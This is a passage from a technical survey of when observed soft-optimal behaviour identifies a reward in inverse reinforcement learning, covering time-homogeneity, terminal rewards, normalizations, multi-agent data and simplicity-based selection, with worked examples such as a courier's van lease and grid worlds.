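If the reward must be the same every week, the policy in the last two weeks is enough to identify it up to a constant. Without that requirement, the policy for all twelve weeks left 36 numbers undetermined.

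### Full access and full action-rank

Cao and colleagues give general conditions for an agent that always starts in the same state s_0. An environment has full access at horizon T if the agent can be in any state when it makes its last choice. Formally, this means P(s_{T−1} = s' | s_0) > 0 for every state s' when the agent picks its actions at random. The observer then sees the last choice in every state.

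The other condition concerns how much the agent can vary the time it spends in each state. Fix a plan of actions a_0, a_1, …, a_{T−2}, and let

d(s) = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t P(s_t = s | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1})

be the discounted expected number of visits to state s. Each plan gives a list of n such numbers. The environment has full action-rank if n of these lists are linearly independent.

**Theorem.** Suppose an environment has full access and full action-rank at horizon T, and the observer knows the policy and the terminal reward. Then any two time-homogeneous rewards that fit differ only by a constant. If the environment has full access but not full action-rank, the reward is not identified.

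The proof starts from the last step. Write v(s) for the unknown value V_{T−1}(s). The formula for consistent rewards gives

r(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) g(s').

Everything on the right except v is known, so the nm unknown rewards have become n unknown values. Because r is also the reward at every earlier step, we can substitute it into the soft Bellman equations there:

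V_t(s) = v(s) + λ log( π_{T−1}(a|s) / π_t(a|s) ) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) (V_{t+1}(s') − g(s')).

This holds for every action, including ones the agent rarely takes. We can therefore follow any plan from the start, replacing V_1, then V_2, and so on until only v is left. The result is

V_0(s_0) = Σ_s d(s) v(s) + G,

where G is a number that depends on the plan and that the observer can compute. The left-hand side is the same for every plan, so subtracting the equations for two plans gives a linear equation in v alone. With n independent lists of visits, there are n−1 independent equations of this kind, and they determine v up to a constant. The constant stays free because the visits in every plan add up to the same total, 1 + γ + … + γ^{T−1}.

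In the two-state example, starting in A, the plan "stay" visits A twice and the plan "move" visits each state once. The lists (2, 0) and (1, 1) are independent. The two equations are

V_0(A) = 2v(A) + log(0.5/0.2)

V_0(A) = v(A) + v(B) + log(0.5/0.8),

and subtracting them gives v(B) − v(A) = log 4, as before.

When transitions are random, the converse needs a broader notion of a plan. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to X or Y. From X, action 1 leads to P and action 2 to Q, while from Y, action 1 leads to Q and action 2 to P. If the plan fixes the next action before the toss, the agent reaches P half the time with either action, but if the plan lets the action depend on the toss, the agent can always reach P. Cao and colleagues mention that one can treat such state-dependent rules as actions in a larger set. Full action-rank then covers everything the agent can do.

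### How long a horizon is needed

Cao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it can only go to A, and from C only to B. It starts in A, there is no discounting, and T = 7. Three of its possible paths are:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

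A change k in the reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if it adds the same total to every path. Comparing the first two rows gives k(B) = k(C), and comparing the first and third then gives k(A) = k(B). So k is constant, and the reward is identified up to that constant.

The seven steps come from a general rule for environments without randomness. Suppose the agent can return to its starting state by loops of R and R' steps, where R and R' have no common factor, and can reach every state within d steps. Then any horizon of at least d + RR' is long enough. Here the loops have lengths 2 and 3 and d is 1, so the rule gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. If the agent can stay in its starting state, d + 1 steps are enough, which is two steps in our two-state example.

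The rule is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-state example, five steps are already enough to identify the reward, as the paths ABABA, ABACB and ACBAC show. Four steps are not enough, because the only paths are ABAB, ABAC and ACBA. Each visits A exactly twice, so we can add any amount to the reward in A without changing the behaviour. The environment therefore lacks full action-rank at T = 4, even though it has full access, since the paths end in B, C and A.

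Some environments fail at every horizon. Cao and colleagues prove that identification from a starting state requires full access at the observed horizon or some longer one, and their proof finds three obstacles:

- The agent can never reach some state, so its choices there are never observed.
- The agent can never return to its starting state. It collects that state's reward once whatever it does, so we can add any amount to it.
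- The lengths of all loops through the starting state share a common factor greater than 1. The states then fall into groups that the agent visits in a fixed order, as A and B do when it always alternates.

For groups, Cao and colleagues add c to the reward in one group and subtract c/γ in the next, so the two changes cancel after discounting. Behaviour would stay the same even if they did not cancel, because the agent cannot control when it visits each group.

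The bounds on the horizon also hold in random environments if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Weighted combinations of these actions, with negative weights allowed, then reproduce the effect of moving to any chosen next state for certain. The van lease does not meet this condition, because a worn van can be sound, worn or broken a week later and the courier has only two actions, but its reward is still identified, as we saw.

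### Rewards of runs and rewards of actions

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two things an observer might learn. Weak identification means learning the total reward of every possible run, up to a constant for each starting state. Strong identification means learning the reward of every action in every state, up to a single constant.

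In an environment without randomness and with a single starting state, they prove that weak identification always holds. We can see why by adding up the formula for consistent rewards along a run. The values telescope, leaving

Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) + γ^T g(s_T) = V_0(s_0) + λ Σ_t γ^t log π_t(a_t|s_t).

The observer knows the last sum, and V_0(s_0) is the same for every run from s_0. This argument also works for rewards that change over time. But when the reward is the same at every step, all these totals are made of the same nm numbers, so the observer may be able to solve for them. With γ = 1 and one starting state, Kim and colleagues count how often each run takes each action in each state. Strong identification holds exactly when the table of these counts has rank nm. Cao and colleagues only need to count visits to states, because they get the differences between actions from the last step.

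Kim and colleagues define when the runs are varied enough using a graph with one node for each state-action pair. They call the graph coverable if, for some starting node and some fixed number T_0, the agent can reach any node in exactly T_0 steps. Given weak identification, a run with at least 2T_0 transitions is then long enough for strong identification. This bound can also be higher than necessary. In the two-state example, T_0 is 2, so the bound is four transitions, or five choices, but two choices are enough.

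If the agent can get from every node to every other, being coverable is the same as being aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. If such an environment is not aperiodic, requiring the same reward at every step does not pin the reward down at any horizon. A computer can check for aperiodicity in time proportional to the number of links in the graph. A single state where the agent can stay put makes the graph aperiodic, because it provides a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stand still.

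Even weak identification can fail when transitions are random. In one counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability. One reward is c everywhere, and another is c + 10 in one special state and c elsewhere. The agent's actions don't affect its chance of visiting the special state, so it picks them uniformly at random under both rewards. But runs that pass through the special state have a higher total under the second reward.

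Kim and colleagues use the same example to argue against the maximum entropy IRL formula, in which a higher total reward makes a run more likely. Under the second reward, that formula makes runs through the special state more frequent, although no policy can do this. Kim and colleagues left open whether weak identification ever holds in random environments. Cao and colleagues' result for environments with enough actions shows that it can, because strong identification implies weak identification.

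### A test on the environment alone

Checking full action-rank directly means comparing plans, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, avoid this by treating the rewards and the values as unknowns together. With no terminal reward, the equations are

r(s,a) − V_t(s) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') = λ log π_t(a|s),

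one for each step, action and state that the agent can reach at that step. They are linear in the nm rewards and the Tn values. Some time-homogeneous reward fits the policy exactly when the system has a solution.

To find out whether the reward is identified, an observer can set the right-hand side to zero and solve again. The reward parts of these solutions are the changes to the reward that leave the policy the same. If they form a one-dimensional space, the reward is identified up to an additive constant. The policy appears only on the right-hand side, so the observer can run this test before watching the agent.

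Shehab and colleagues applied the test to 5-by-5 grids with a horizon of 15 and a single starting cell. The agent can go up, down, left or right. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. With 25 cells and four actions, the system has 475 unknowns and at most 1,500 equations, which is a small problem for a computer. There are about 268 million plans of 14 actions, not counting plans that react to what happens.

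On the open grid, the reward is identified from any starting cell. When Shehab and colleagues removed the option to stay in the same cell, the reward was no longer identified. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every move then takes the agent to a square of the other colour. The agent is on a white square at every other step whatever it does, so adding the same amount to the reward of every white square doesn't change its behaviour.

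They also tried two grids with obstacles, and in both the reward was not identified:

- In one, the agent starts inside a strip of cells that it can leave but never re-enter. The undetectable changes to the reward lie along the strip.
- In the other, a wall allows only upward movement in the left column, and the agent starts at the bottom of it. The undetectable changes lie along that column. The agent passes through those cells in a fixed order, so their rewards have no effect on its choices.

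Behaviour can identify the reward despite an obstacle if we know more about the reward's form. In the grid with the wall, Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. They assumed that the reward is the negative of a weighted sum of the agent's distances to the two, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, so only the two weights were unknown. Behaviour identified the reward in all four arrangements they tried.

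In three of these arrangements, even the constant was determined. Adding a constant to a reward of this form usually means it is no longer a weighted sum of the two distances, so the assumption excludes it. The exception is when the landmarks are in opposite corners. The two distances then add up to eight in every cell, so raising both weights by the same amount only adds a constant.

### Behaviour can contradict the assumption

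Any policy with positive probabilities fits some reward that may change at every step, but most such policies fit no reward that stays the same. In the two-state example, suppose the agent headed for B at step 0 with probability 0.8 from A but only 0.7 from B, and still chose evenly at step 1. Its choices in A would imply that r(B) exceeds r(A) by 1.386, while its choices in B would imply a difference of 0.847, so no single reward could fit both.

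The test is harder to pass when the horizon is longer. In the van lease, a time-homogeneous reward has six numbers, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change behaviour. The policies that such rewards can produce therefore form a five-dimensional set within the 36-dimensional set of all policies. A courier who chose the probability of booking a service at random for each condition and week would almost certainly fail the test.

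If a policy fails the test, something in the model is wrong, but the reward doesn't necessarily change. The state may leave out something the courier responds to, or the courier may not be soft-optimal. Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward is constant either. The policy in the two-state example passes, yet "Likes the trip" and "Paid to enter B" fit it equally well. An observer who rejects those two accounts is relying on the assumption that the reward is constant.

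When the policies are estimated, the test also needs a lot of data. In a simulation with a 50-step horizon and a reward that switched five times, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* reports that 200,000 recorded runs revealed about one switch on average, and that finding all five took eight million.

If an agent always takes the best action, requiring the same reward at every step narrows the set of rewards that fit its behaviour, but the behaviour still constrains the reward only through inequalities, not equations. Like requiring the reward to depend only on the state, this also makes the set sensitive to small errors about the environment. Metelli and colleagues construct two two-step environments in which the expert behaves identically and the transition probabilities differ by an arbitrarily small amount. With rewards between −1 and 1 that are the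 same at every step, the sets that fit in the two environments are at least 1/4 apart.

### The terminal reward has to be known

Identification also depends on the terminal reward. Take any time-homogeneous r and terminal reward g that fit the policy, and any function w of the state. Then the reward

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + w(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) w(s'),

with terminal reward g + w, fits equally well. This is potential shaping with the same potential w at every step, including the last. It adds w(s) to the total value of every action in state s, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The new reward is still time-homogeneous, because w does not change over time.

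In the two-state example, suppose w is 0 in A and −1.386 in B. The reward of −0.693 in A and 0.693 in B then becomes −0.693 for heading to A and 0.693 for heading to B, from either state. The terminal reward becomes −1.386 for ending in B. At step 1, the extra reward for heading to B exactly offsets the loss from ending there, so the agent chooses evenly. At step 0, both states are worth the same on arrival, so the agent heads for B four times out of five because of the higher reward for heading there. Both explanations therefore fit the behaviour again, although time-homogeneity had seemed to separate them.

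An observer who guesses g wrong cannot detect the error from the fit, which is still perfect. Suppose a sound van earns a deposit €150 larger than a worn or broken one, but the observer assumes that the deposit is the same for all vans, which amounts to setting w = −g. If a service always makes a worn van sound, the inferred reward for servicing one will be €150 too high in every week, ignoring discounting. The observer would wrongly conclude that couriers like taking worn vans to the garage.

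Suppose the environment would identify the reward if g were known. If g is completely unknown, n numbers remain free, the same n numbers as for an agent that never stops. Time-homogeneity therefore identifies the reward on a finite horizon only because the observer knows the terminal reward g.

The test of time-homogeneity does not require knowing the terminal reward. If some r fits with one terminal reward, shifting it by w gives a reward that fits with any other, so the test has the same result for all of them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* states this as a lemma for any stretch of steps. Its proof adjusts the reward only at the last step of the stretch, which would make the reward change over time, but shifting by w at every step proves the claim.

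Records that stop early raise the same problem, since the values at the first unseen step act as an unknown terminal reward. Assuming that the same reward applies in the unseen steps adds a constraint, because that reward then determines those values too. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, assume a reward that does not change over time and an action that ends the problem, as returning the van early would. They identify rewards and discount factors for agents who foresee their own bias towards the present, without observing the final period or fixing the reward of a reference action.

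## What other assumptions or data single out a reward?

An observer may believe that the reward changes from week to week, or may not know the terminal reward well enough to rely on comparisons with the last step. Other assumptions and other kinds of data can also determine the value function. The observed behaviour could contradict some of these assumptions, but others fit any behaviour, so the observer has to justify them from outside knowledge. Below, we again assume that the terminal reward is known, and the reward may change at every step unless we say otherwise.

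### A known reward for one action

Suppose the observer knows the reward of one action in each state at every step. Call this action a_s. The recursion that we used earlier to count free numbers then gives the value function, starting from v_T = g and working back:

v_t(s) = r_t(s,a_s) − λ log π_t(a_s|s) + γ E[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a_s].

The middle term is large when the agent rarely takes a_s. If a courier rarely takes an action whose reward we know, another action available in that state must be better.

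In the two-state example, we again assume that staying has zero reward. At step 1 the agent stays half the time, so both states have value −log 0.5 = 0.693. At step 0 it stays in A with probability 0.2, so A has value 1.609 + 0.693 = 2.303. It stays in B with probability 0.8, so B has value 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916. These values give the same reward as before: 1.386 for moving from A at step 0, −1.386 for moving from B at step 0, and zero for everything else.

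The agent's indifference between A and B at step 1 comes entirely from the assumption. Both actions must have the same reward in each state at step 1, so fixing the reward for staying fixes every reward at that step. If we had assumed that the reward for staying at step 1 is 1.386 in B and 0 in A, we would have concluded from the same recursion that the agent likes being in B and gets no extra reward for moving there.

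The observed choices can't contradict an assumption of this kind, because the recursion has a solution for every policy with positive probabilities. Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction", which is true in the sense that it excludes no behaviour. But it excludes all but one of the rewards that fit, and that one is correct only if the assumed payoffs are correct.

Getting the assumed rewards wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm. If a service costs €100 in every week and condition, setting its reward to zero raises every other reward by €100 as well. But if a service on a broken van costs €300, an observer who sets all services to zero will underestimate the cost of breakdowns and attribute the couriers' caution with worn vans to a dislike of driving them. With a breakdown probability of 0.2, and ignoring discounting, the inferred reward for driving a worn van in week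 10 is €40 too low compared with the reward for a service.

Measured payoffs are better than assumed ones. If the garage's invoices and the courier's accounts give the cost of a service in each condition, the observer can use those costs instead of a convention. If the accounts also give the earnings from driving in some week, the observer can test the model against them, because the recursion already predicts that number.

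An action that ends the problem is especially informative. Suppose the courier may return the van early for a known payoff that doesn't depend on its condition. There is no next state after the return, so the last term of the recursion disappears. The value of each condition then follows from that week's choices alone, even if the records stop that week. If couriers return a worn van with probability 0.05 and a sound one with probability 0.01, a sound van is worth λ log 5, or 1.61λ, more than a worn one.

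### A known average reward

The observer may know an average over actions instead of the reward of one action. For infinite horizons, van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some fixed reference policy ν. The finite-horizon calculation is similar. If the average is c_t(s), averaging the theorem's formula over ν gives

v_t(s) = c_t(s) + Σ_a ν(a|s) ( −λ log π_t(a|s) + γ E[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a] ).

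If ν always chooses one action, this is the recursion above. If ν is uniform and c is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero, which is another common convention. In the two-state example, this convention gives 0.693 for heading to B and −0.693 for heading to A, from either state, and zero for every action at step 1. These rewards differ from the ones with staying set to zero only in how good they make A and B as starting points.

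The average can also come from an experiment. Van der Laan and colleagues mention auxiliary data that record rewards for actions drawn from ν. For example, a leasing company might have decided by coin toss which vans to service and recorded the takings and costs. The average for each condition and week would then give c_t(s), even if the company had not recorded which vans it serviced.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

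Instead of measuring rewards, the observer can restrict their form. If the reward depends only on the state, r_t(s), it cancels when we compare two actions, and only the continuation values remain:

λ log( π_t(a|s) / π_t(b|s) ) = γ Σ_{s'} [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] v_{t+1}(s').

The agent's choices now directly constrain the value function. For infinite horizons, Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits the policy if and only if these equations have a solution. The reward is then identified up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the function's expected next value depends on the action. They add that the same method works for finite horizons with rewards that change over time.

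In the two-state example, the choices at step 0 give v_1(B) − v_1(A) = 1.386 from either state. At step 1, both actions give the same reward and the episode then ends, so r_1(B) − r_1(A) is also 1.386. Of the three rewards in our original table, only "Likes B" has this form. But r_0(A) and r_0(B) remain undetermined. The agent can't change which state it starts in, so its choices carry no information about that state's reward.

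The same happens on any finite horizon. The equations involve v_1 to v_{T−1} but never v_0, so even in the best case n numbers stay free at step 0, plus one additive constant for each later step. The van lease then has 3 + 11 = 14 free numbers instead of 36. Twelve of these amount to adding a constant to all rewards in a given week, and the other two determine how the three conditions compare in week 0.

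#### Which environments reveal the values

If transitions are deterministic, the reward is identified exactly when all states are linked. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The grid without the option to stay put, which we coloured like a chessboard, also fails this test, because the agent can move from any square only to squares of the opposite colour, so no white square is linked to a black one.

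When transitions are random, links between states are not enough to single out a reward. If an agent has only one action, and that action can lead to any state, all its states are linked, but it behaves the same way under every reward because it never makes a choice. Cao and colleagues use this case to correct an earlier result by Fu, Luo and Levine, which relied on a similar condition without saying precisely what the actions have to achieve. Links are enough if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

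#### How behaviour can contradict the assumption

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is strong enough for behaviour to refute it. On a finite horizon the last step gives the sharpest test, because the observer knows v_T = g and the equations then fully determine the probabilities of the last choice. In the two-state example the agent should choose evenly at step 1, and it does. In our earlier figures for the van lease, couriers in week 11 serviced a worn van with probability 0.3, which rules out a reward that depends only on the van's condition. Under such a reward, a service would carry no penalty and could only raise the expected deposit, so the couriers would choose it at least half the time.

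The driver who corrects half of the car's distance from the centre of the lane fails the test too. Under a state-only reward, the total value of a correction depends only on where the car will end up, so the driver would aim for the same spot from every position and correct the whole distance. The condition that Cao and colleagues derive for linear systems with an infinite horizon leads to the same conclusion. When no state-only reward fits exactly, they suggest a least-squares solution of the equations, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

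#### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, relies on this restriction. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of an imitating agent, and at the same time trains the imitator to produce transitions that the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier gives each transition the score

f(s,a,s') = u(s) + γ h(s') − h(s),

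where u is meant to be the reward and h the value function. The estimated probability that the transition came from the expert is exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with π the imitator's policy.

Once the imitator behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible classifier always outputs one half. Then exp(f) = π(a|s), so the score equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. Kang points out that an observer could have learned this from the recorded choices without adversarial training. The method adds the division of the score into u and h, and whether that division is right depends on the environment.

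Kang proves for infinite horizons that u is the true reward up to a constant if four conditions hold:

- The true reward and the function u depend only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- All states are linked, and each is a possible next state.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

If u may also depend on the action, any h fits, because u can be adjusted to compensate, so the original ambiguity returns. If transitions are random, the score depends on which next state occurs, but the expert's probability of choosing the action does not, so the two may never match. A later variant removes this mismatch by replacing h(s') with its expected value. Kang notes that the variant still needs actions varied enough to distinguish the states' values.

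### Two agents with the same reward

The observer can also collect more behaviour, as long as it comes from different circumstances. Return to the two-state example and let x be the extra reward for heading to B at step 0 and y the extra reward for being there at step 1. The agent we have been watching, with γ = 1, tells us that x + y = 1.386. Now suppose a second agent has the same reward but discounts the next step by half. Its log odds of heading for B are x + y/2, and each of our three rewards makes a different prediction:

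| Reward | x | y | Second agent heads for B with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the trip | 1.386 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Likes B | 0 | 1.386 | 0.67 |
| Paid to enter B | 6.386 | −5 | 0.98 |

Observing one more policy therefore separates explanations that no amount of data on the first agent could. A change in the environment can have the same effect as impatience. If the second agent is patient but its attempts to move fail half the time, its log odds of trying to move from A are also x + y/2, provided it receives the reward for moving whenever it tries, even if the attempt fails.

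Cao and colleagues prove a general version for infinite horizons. They consider two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition laws. For each agent, the reward can be written in terms of the agent's policy and value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with both value functions as unknowns. If at least one of the two functions is constant in every solution of the equations without the policy terms, then either no reward fits both policies or the reward is identified up to a constant.

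Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that is easy to check. The equations have 2n unknowns and still hold when a constant is added to the reward, so the matrix of coefficients can have rank at most 2n − 1. They prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. If only the discount factors differ, the requirement on the environment is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from one agent.

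#### Two discount factors on a finite horizon

We can see why the requirements coincide, and what a finite horizon changes, by asking which changes to the reward neither agent would react to. Such a change must be potential shaping for both agents, with a potential Φ for the agent with discount factor γ and a potential Ψ for the one with discount factor γ'. Setting the two shaping terms equal and rearranging gives

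Φ_t(s) − Ψ_t(s) = E[γΦ_{t+1}(s') − γ'Ψ_{t+1}(s') | s,a] for every action a.

The right-hand side must be the same for every action. If only constants have this property, γΦ − γ'Ψ is constant across states at every step from 1 onward. The equation then makes Φ − Ψ constant across states as well, and since γ and γ' differ, both potentials must be constant. The reward at each of these steps is therefore identified up to an additive constant. At step 0 the potential can still be any function of the state, because no earlier choice depends on it. The van lease has 14 free numbers, as it did with a state-only reward, but the observer now knows how the rewards for driving and servicing compare.

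Observed behaviour can contradict the assumption that the agents share a reward. With no terminal reward, two agents that share a reward must make the last choice with the same probabilities, however much their patience differs. The second agent in our example must also favour B equally from A and from B, because the first one does. These checks can miss some differences in taste. If the second agent likes being in B less, it will look like an agent with the same taste for B and a different reward for the trip.

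#### Experiments with several agents

Cao and colleagues tried this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They computed the policies of two agents with discount factors 0.95 and 0.25 and then searched numerically, from six random starting points, for a reward that fits both policies. The search consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as when they used only the first policy.

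Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, the highest possible, in all of them. The rank condition also held on a grid of 100 cells where a random move replaced the agent's with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. One environment with two discount factors also worked.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents can identify the reward when part of the state changes independently of them. For example, if parcels are plentiful in some weeks and scarce in others whatever couriers do, adding €50 to the reward for every action in plentiful weeks doesn't change any courier's choices, whatever their discount factor and however good their garage. On a grid where wind moves the agent, adding experts who faced different winds narrowed down the reward until there were four experts, and further experts didn't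 narrow it any more.

Another example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls by itself. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The reward was identified exactly, including the constant, once it was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment.

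#### When the agents are too similar

If two agents barely differ, their behaviour identifies the reward in principle, but in practice small errors in measuring that behaviour are magnified too much to recover it. In the two-state example, y is twice the difference between the two agents' log odds when their discount factors are 1 and 0.5. When the discount factors are 1 and 0.9, y is ten times the difference, so an error of 0.05 in the difference becomes an error of 0.5 in y.

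Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by comparing the largest singular value of the system of equations with the second smallest. Singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions, and the smallest is always zero here because of the free constant. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make a matrix seem to have a higher rank than it does. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a threshold for trusting the result. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the second smallest singular value has to exceed ε √(2m) times the larger discount factor.

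### Looking for the simplest reward

An observer who sees only one agent and knows none of the payoffs can still prefer simple rewards to complicated ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* develops two versions of this idea for finite horizons.

#### The fewest changes over time

One version selects the consistent reward that minimises the number of steps at which r_{t+1} differs from r_t. A reward that never changes achieves the minimum of zero, so in the two-state example this rule selects −0.693 in A and 0.693 in B, up to a constant.

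Finding the minimum might seem to require trying every combination of change points, but a greedy algorithm solves the problem exactly:

1. Start at the end of the problem, where the observer knows the terminal reward.
2. Find the longest final stretch of steps that a single unchanging reward can explain. Repeated halving of the interval locates its first step, and each trial only requires solving a linear system.
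3. Choose such a reward and compute the value function at the start of the stretch.
4. Treat that value function as the terminal reward of the remaining, shorter problem, and repeat.

The proof compares the greedy solution with any other. If one reward explains a stretch of steps, it also explains every part of that stretch. As we saw for unknown terminal rewards, whether any reward explains a stretch doesn't depend on the value function at its end. So no other solution can have its last change earlier than the greedy solution's last change, and the same holds for the second-last change and so on back to the start. No other solution can therefore reach step 0 with fewer changes.

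More than one reward can achieve the minimum number of changes. If a stretch lasts only one step, the values of all states at that step remain free. If a courier picked 36 probabilities at random, almost certainly no two consecutive weeks would fit the same reward. The minimum would then be eleven changes, the most possible in twelve weeks, and every consistent reward would count as equally simple. Behaviour can't contradict the rule outright, because the rule always returns an answer, but a low minimum over a long horizon is evidence that the reward is stable for long periods.

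In the earlier experiment on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five changes, the algorithm found the correct change points for all ten random rewards when given the exact policy. When the policy is estimated from limited data, the algorithm accepts any reward that fits within the margin of error, so it tends to miss changes and never reported more than there were. It found 3.5 changes on average with one million recorded runs and 4.8 with four million.

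#### The fewest features

The other version assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, or features, whose weights vary over time. For example, an animal might value home and water, and grow thirstier during the day. The observer knows neither the features nor the weights. If the rewards for each step are the columns of an nm × T matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. The task is then to find the consistent reward with the lowest rank.

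Minimising rank is hard in general, so the paper instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values. This standard substitute makes the problem convex, so computers can solve it efficiently.

The two-state example is too small for this rule to single out a reward. "Likes B" uses one feature, and so does the reward that sets staying to zero. The substitute, the sum of singular values, doesn't decide between them either. Its smallest possible value is 1.386, and if we centre the rewards on zero, every split of the preference for B into x and y reaches that minimum as long as neither x nor y is negative. The rule excludes "Paid to enter B", where large rewards of opposite sign nearly cancel. A longer horizon makes the rule more restrictive, because the same few features must then explain the behaviour at many steps.

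In the experiment, the true reward had two features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, with weights that drifted at random over 50 steps. The method recovered both features and their weights, up to shifts and changes of scale. The recovered reward then gave policies for two altered grids, one with walls and one with "sticky" cells where every action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. The table shows how well each policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, measured by log-likelihood (closer to zero is better).

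| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the fewest-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL, which assumes drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with an unchanging reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The fewest-features reward did almost as well as the true one. On the grid with walls, keeping the old policy worked better than using either reward inferred by the other methods. The test suited the new method, because the true reward had only two features and the maximum entropy method was limited to a fixed reward, although the true one changed. If an agent's real reward needed many features, the new method would still return the simplest reward it could find, and that reward would fit the original behaviour just as well.

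### Choices built into estimators

A program that estimates a reward has to return one, so it selects one of the consistent rewards even if its user has not chosen a rule for doing so. In the random problem with ten states, Cao and colleagues also ran their search with only one agent's policy. From each of six random starting points, the search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward. Nothing else distinguished the consistent rewards, so the starting point influenced which one the search found.

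Some methods explicitly state a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* picks one with a least-squares criterion, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. This gives the estimator a definite target, so it makes sense to ask how fast its error shrinks with more data. The paper says this resolves the ambiguity, in the sense that the added criterion selects one of the rewards that fit.

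A simple rule of this type picks the consistent reward whose square is smallest on average over the agent's runs. In the two-state example, it divides the preference for B equally, with 0.693 for the trip and 0.693 for being there. Squaring penalises one large reward more than two small ones with the same total, so the rule spreads the reward over time. It would divide the preference the same way even if the agent cared only about the trip.

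Some methods also single out a reward by setting the value function to zero. van der Laan and colleagues do this deliberately. They use the resulting log-policy reward to compare policies in the same environment, where every reward consistent with the behaviour gives the same comparison, and as the starting point for computing the reward that has a known average in each state. In other methods, the zero value function is a side effect of the formula for the probability of a trajectory. Cao and colleagues show this for guided cost learning, a maximum entropy method for finite horizons. If the method may fit a different reward at each step, the logarithm of the policy, plus any constant for each step, fits the recorded trajectories perfectly. This is the true reward only if, at each step, all states are equally valuable to the agent.

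How strongly the formula favours this reward depends on how random the environment is. In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, all consistent rewards give each run the same total, up to a constant. The formula therefore assigns them the same likelihood, and the choice among them depends on something else, such as where the search starts. If every action can lead to every state, only the log-policy reward fits, up to a constant for each step. Collecting more trajectories then strengthens the method's conclusion that the agent never looks ahead, even if the agent does plan ahead.

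## When does choosing the wrong fitting reward matter?

A program that has to pick one reward that fits the agent's behaviour will rarely pick the agent's own. Whether that does harm depends on how we use the reward.

### Where any fitting reward will do

Any consistent reward is, by definition, good enough for imitating the agent in the environment where we watched it. All consistent rewards also rank policies in that environment the same way, as the telescoping sum showed.

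Rewards that fit the same behaviour still agree after some changes, such as a fall in the temperature λ, which makes the agent less random. Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, which adds the same amount, Φ_t(s), to the total value of every action in state s at any temperature, so they give the same new policy. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-state example, all three rewards give odds of 16 to 1 that the agent heads for B, up from 4 to 1.

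Choosing the wrong fitting reward also doesn't matter when an intervention adds or subtracts a known amount of reward. If we subtract 1 for being in B at step 1, the agent's total preference for B falls from 1.386 to 0.386, regardless of how that total is split between the trip and the stay. All three rewards then predict a probability of 0.60 for B.

### Why the shaping terms stop cancelling

Now let the transition law change from P to P̃ and the discount factor from γ to γ̃. The difference between two consistent rewards still contains the old P and γ, because we computed it from behaviour in the old environment. We can split it into two parts:

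Φ_t(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) Φ_{t+1}(s') = [ Φ_t(s) − γ̃ Σ_{s'} P̃(s'|s,a) Φ_{t+1}(s') ] + Σ_{s'} [ γ̃ P̃(s'|s,a) − γ P(s'|s,a) ] Φ_{t+1}(s').

The part in the first brackets is potential shaping for the new environment, so it doesn't affect choices. The last sum acts like an extra reward that generally differs between actions. It appears because the reward was calculated with the old environment's transition probabilities, which differ from the new ones.

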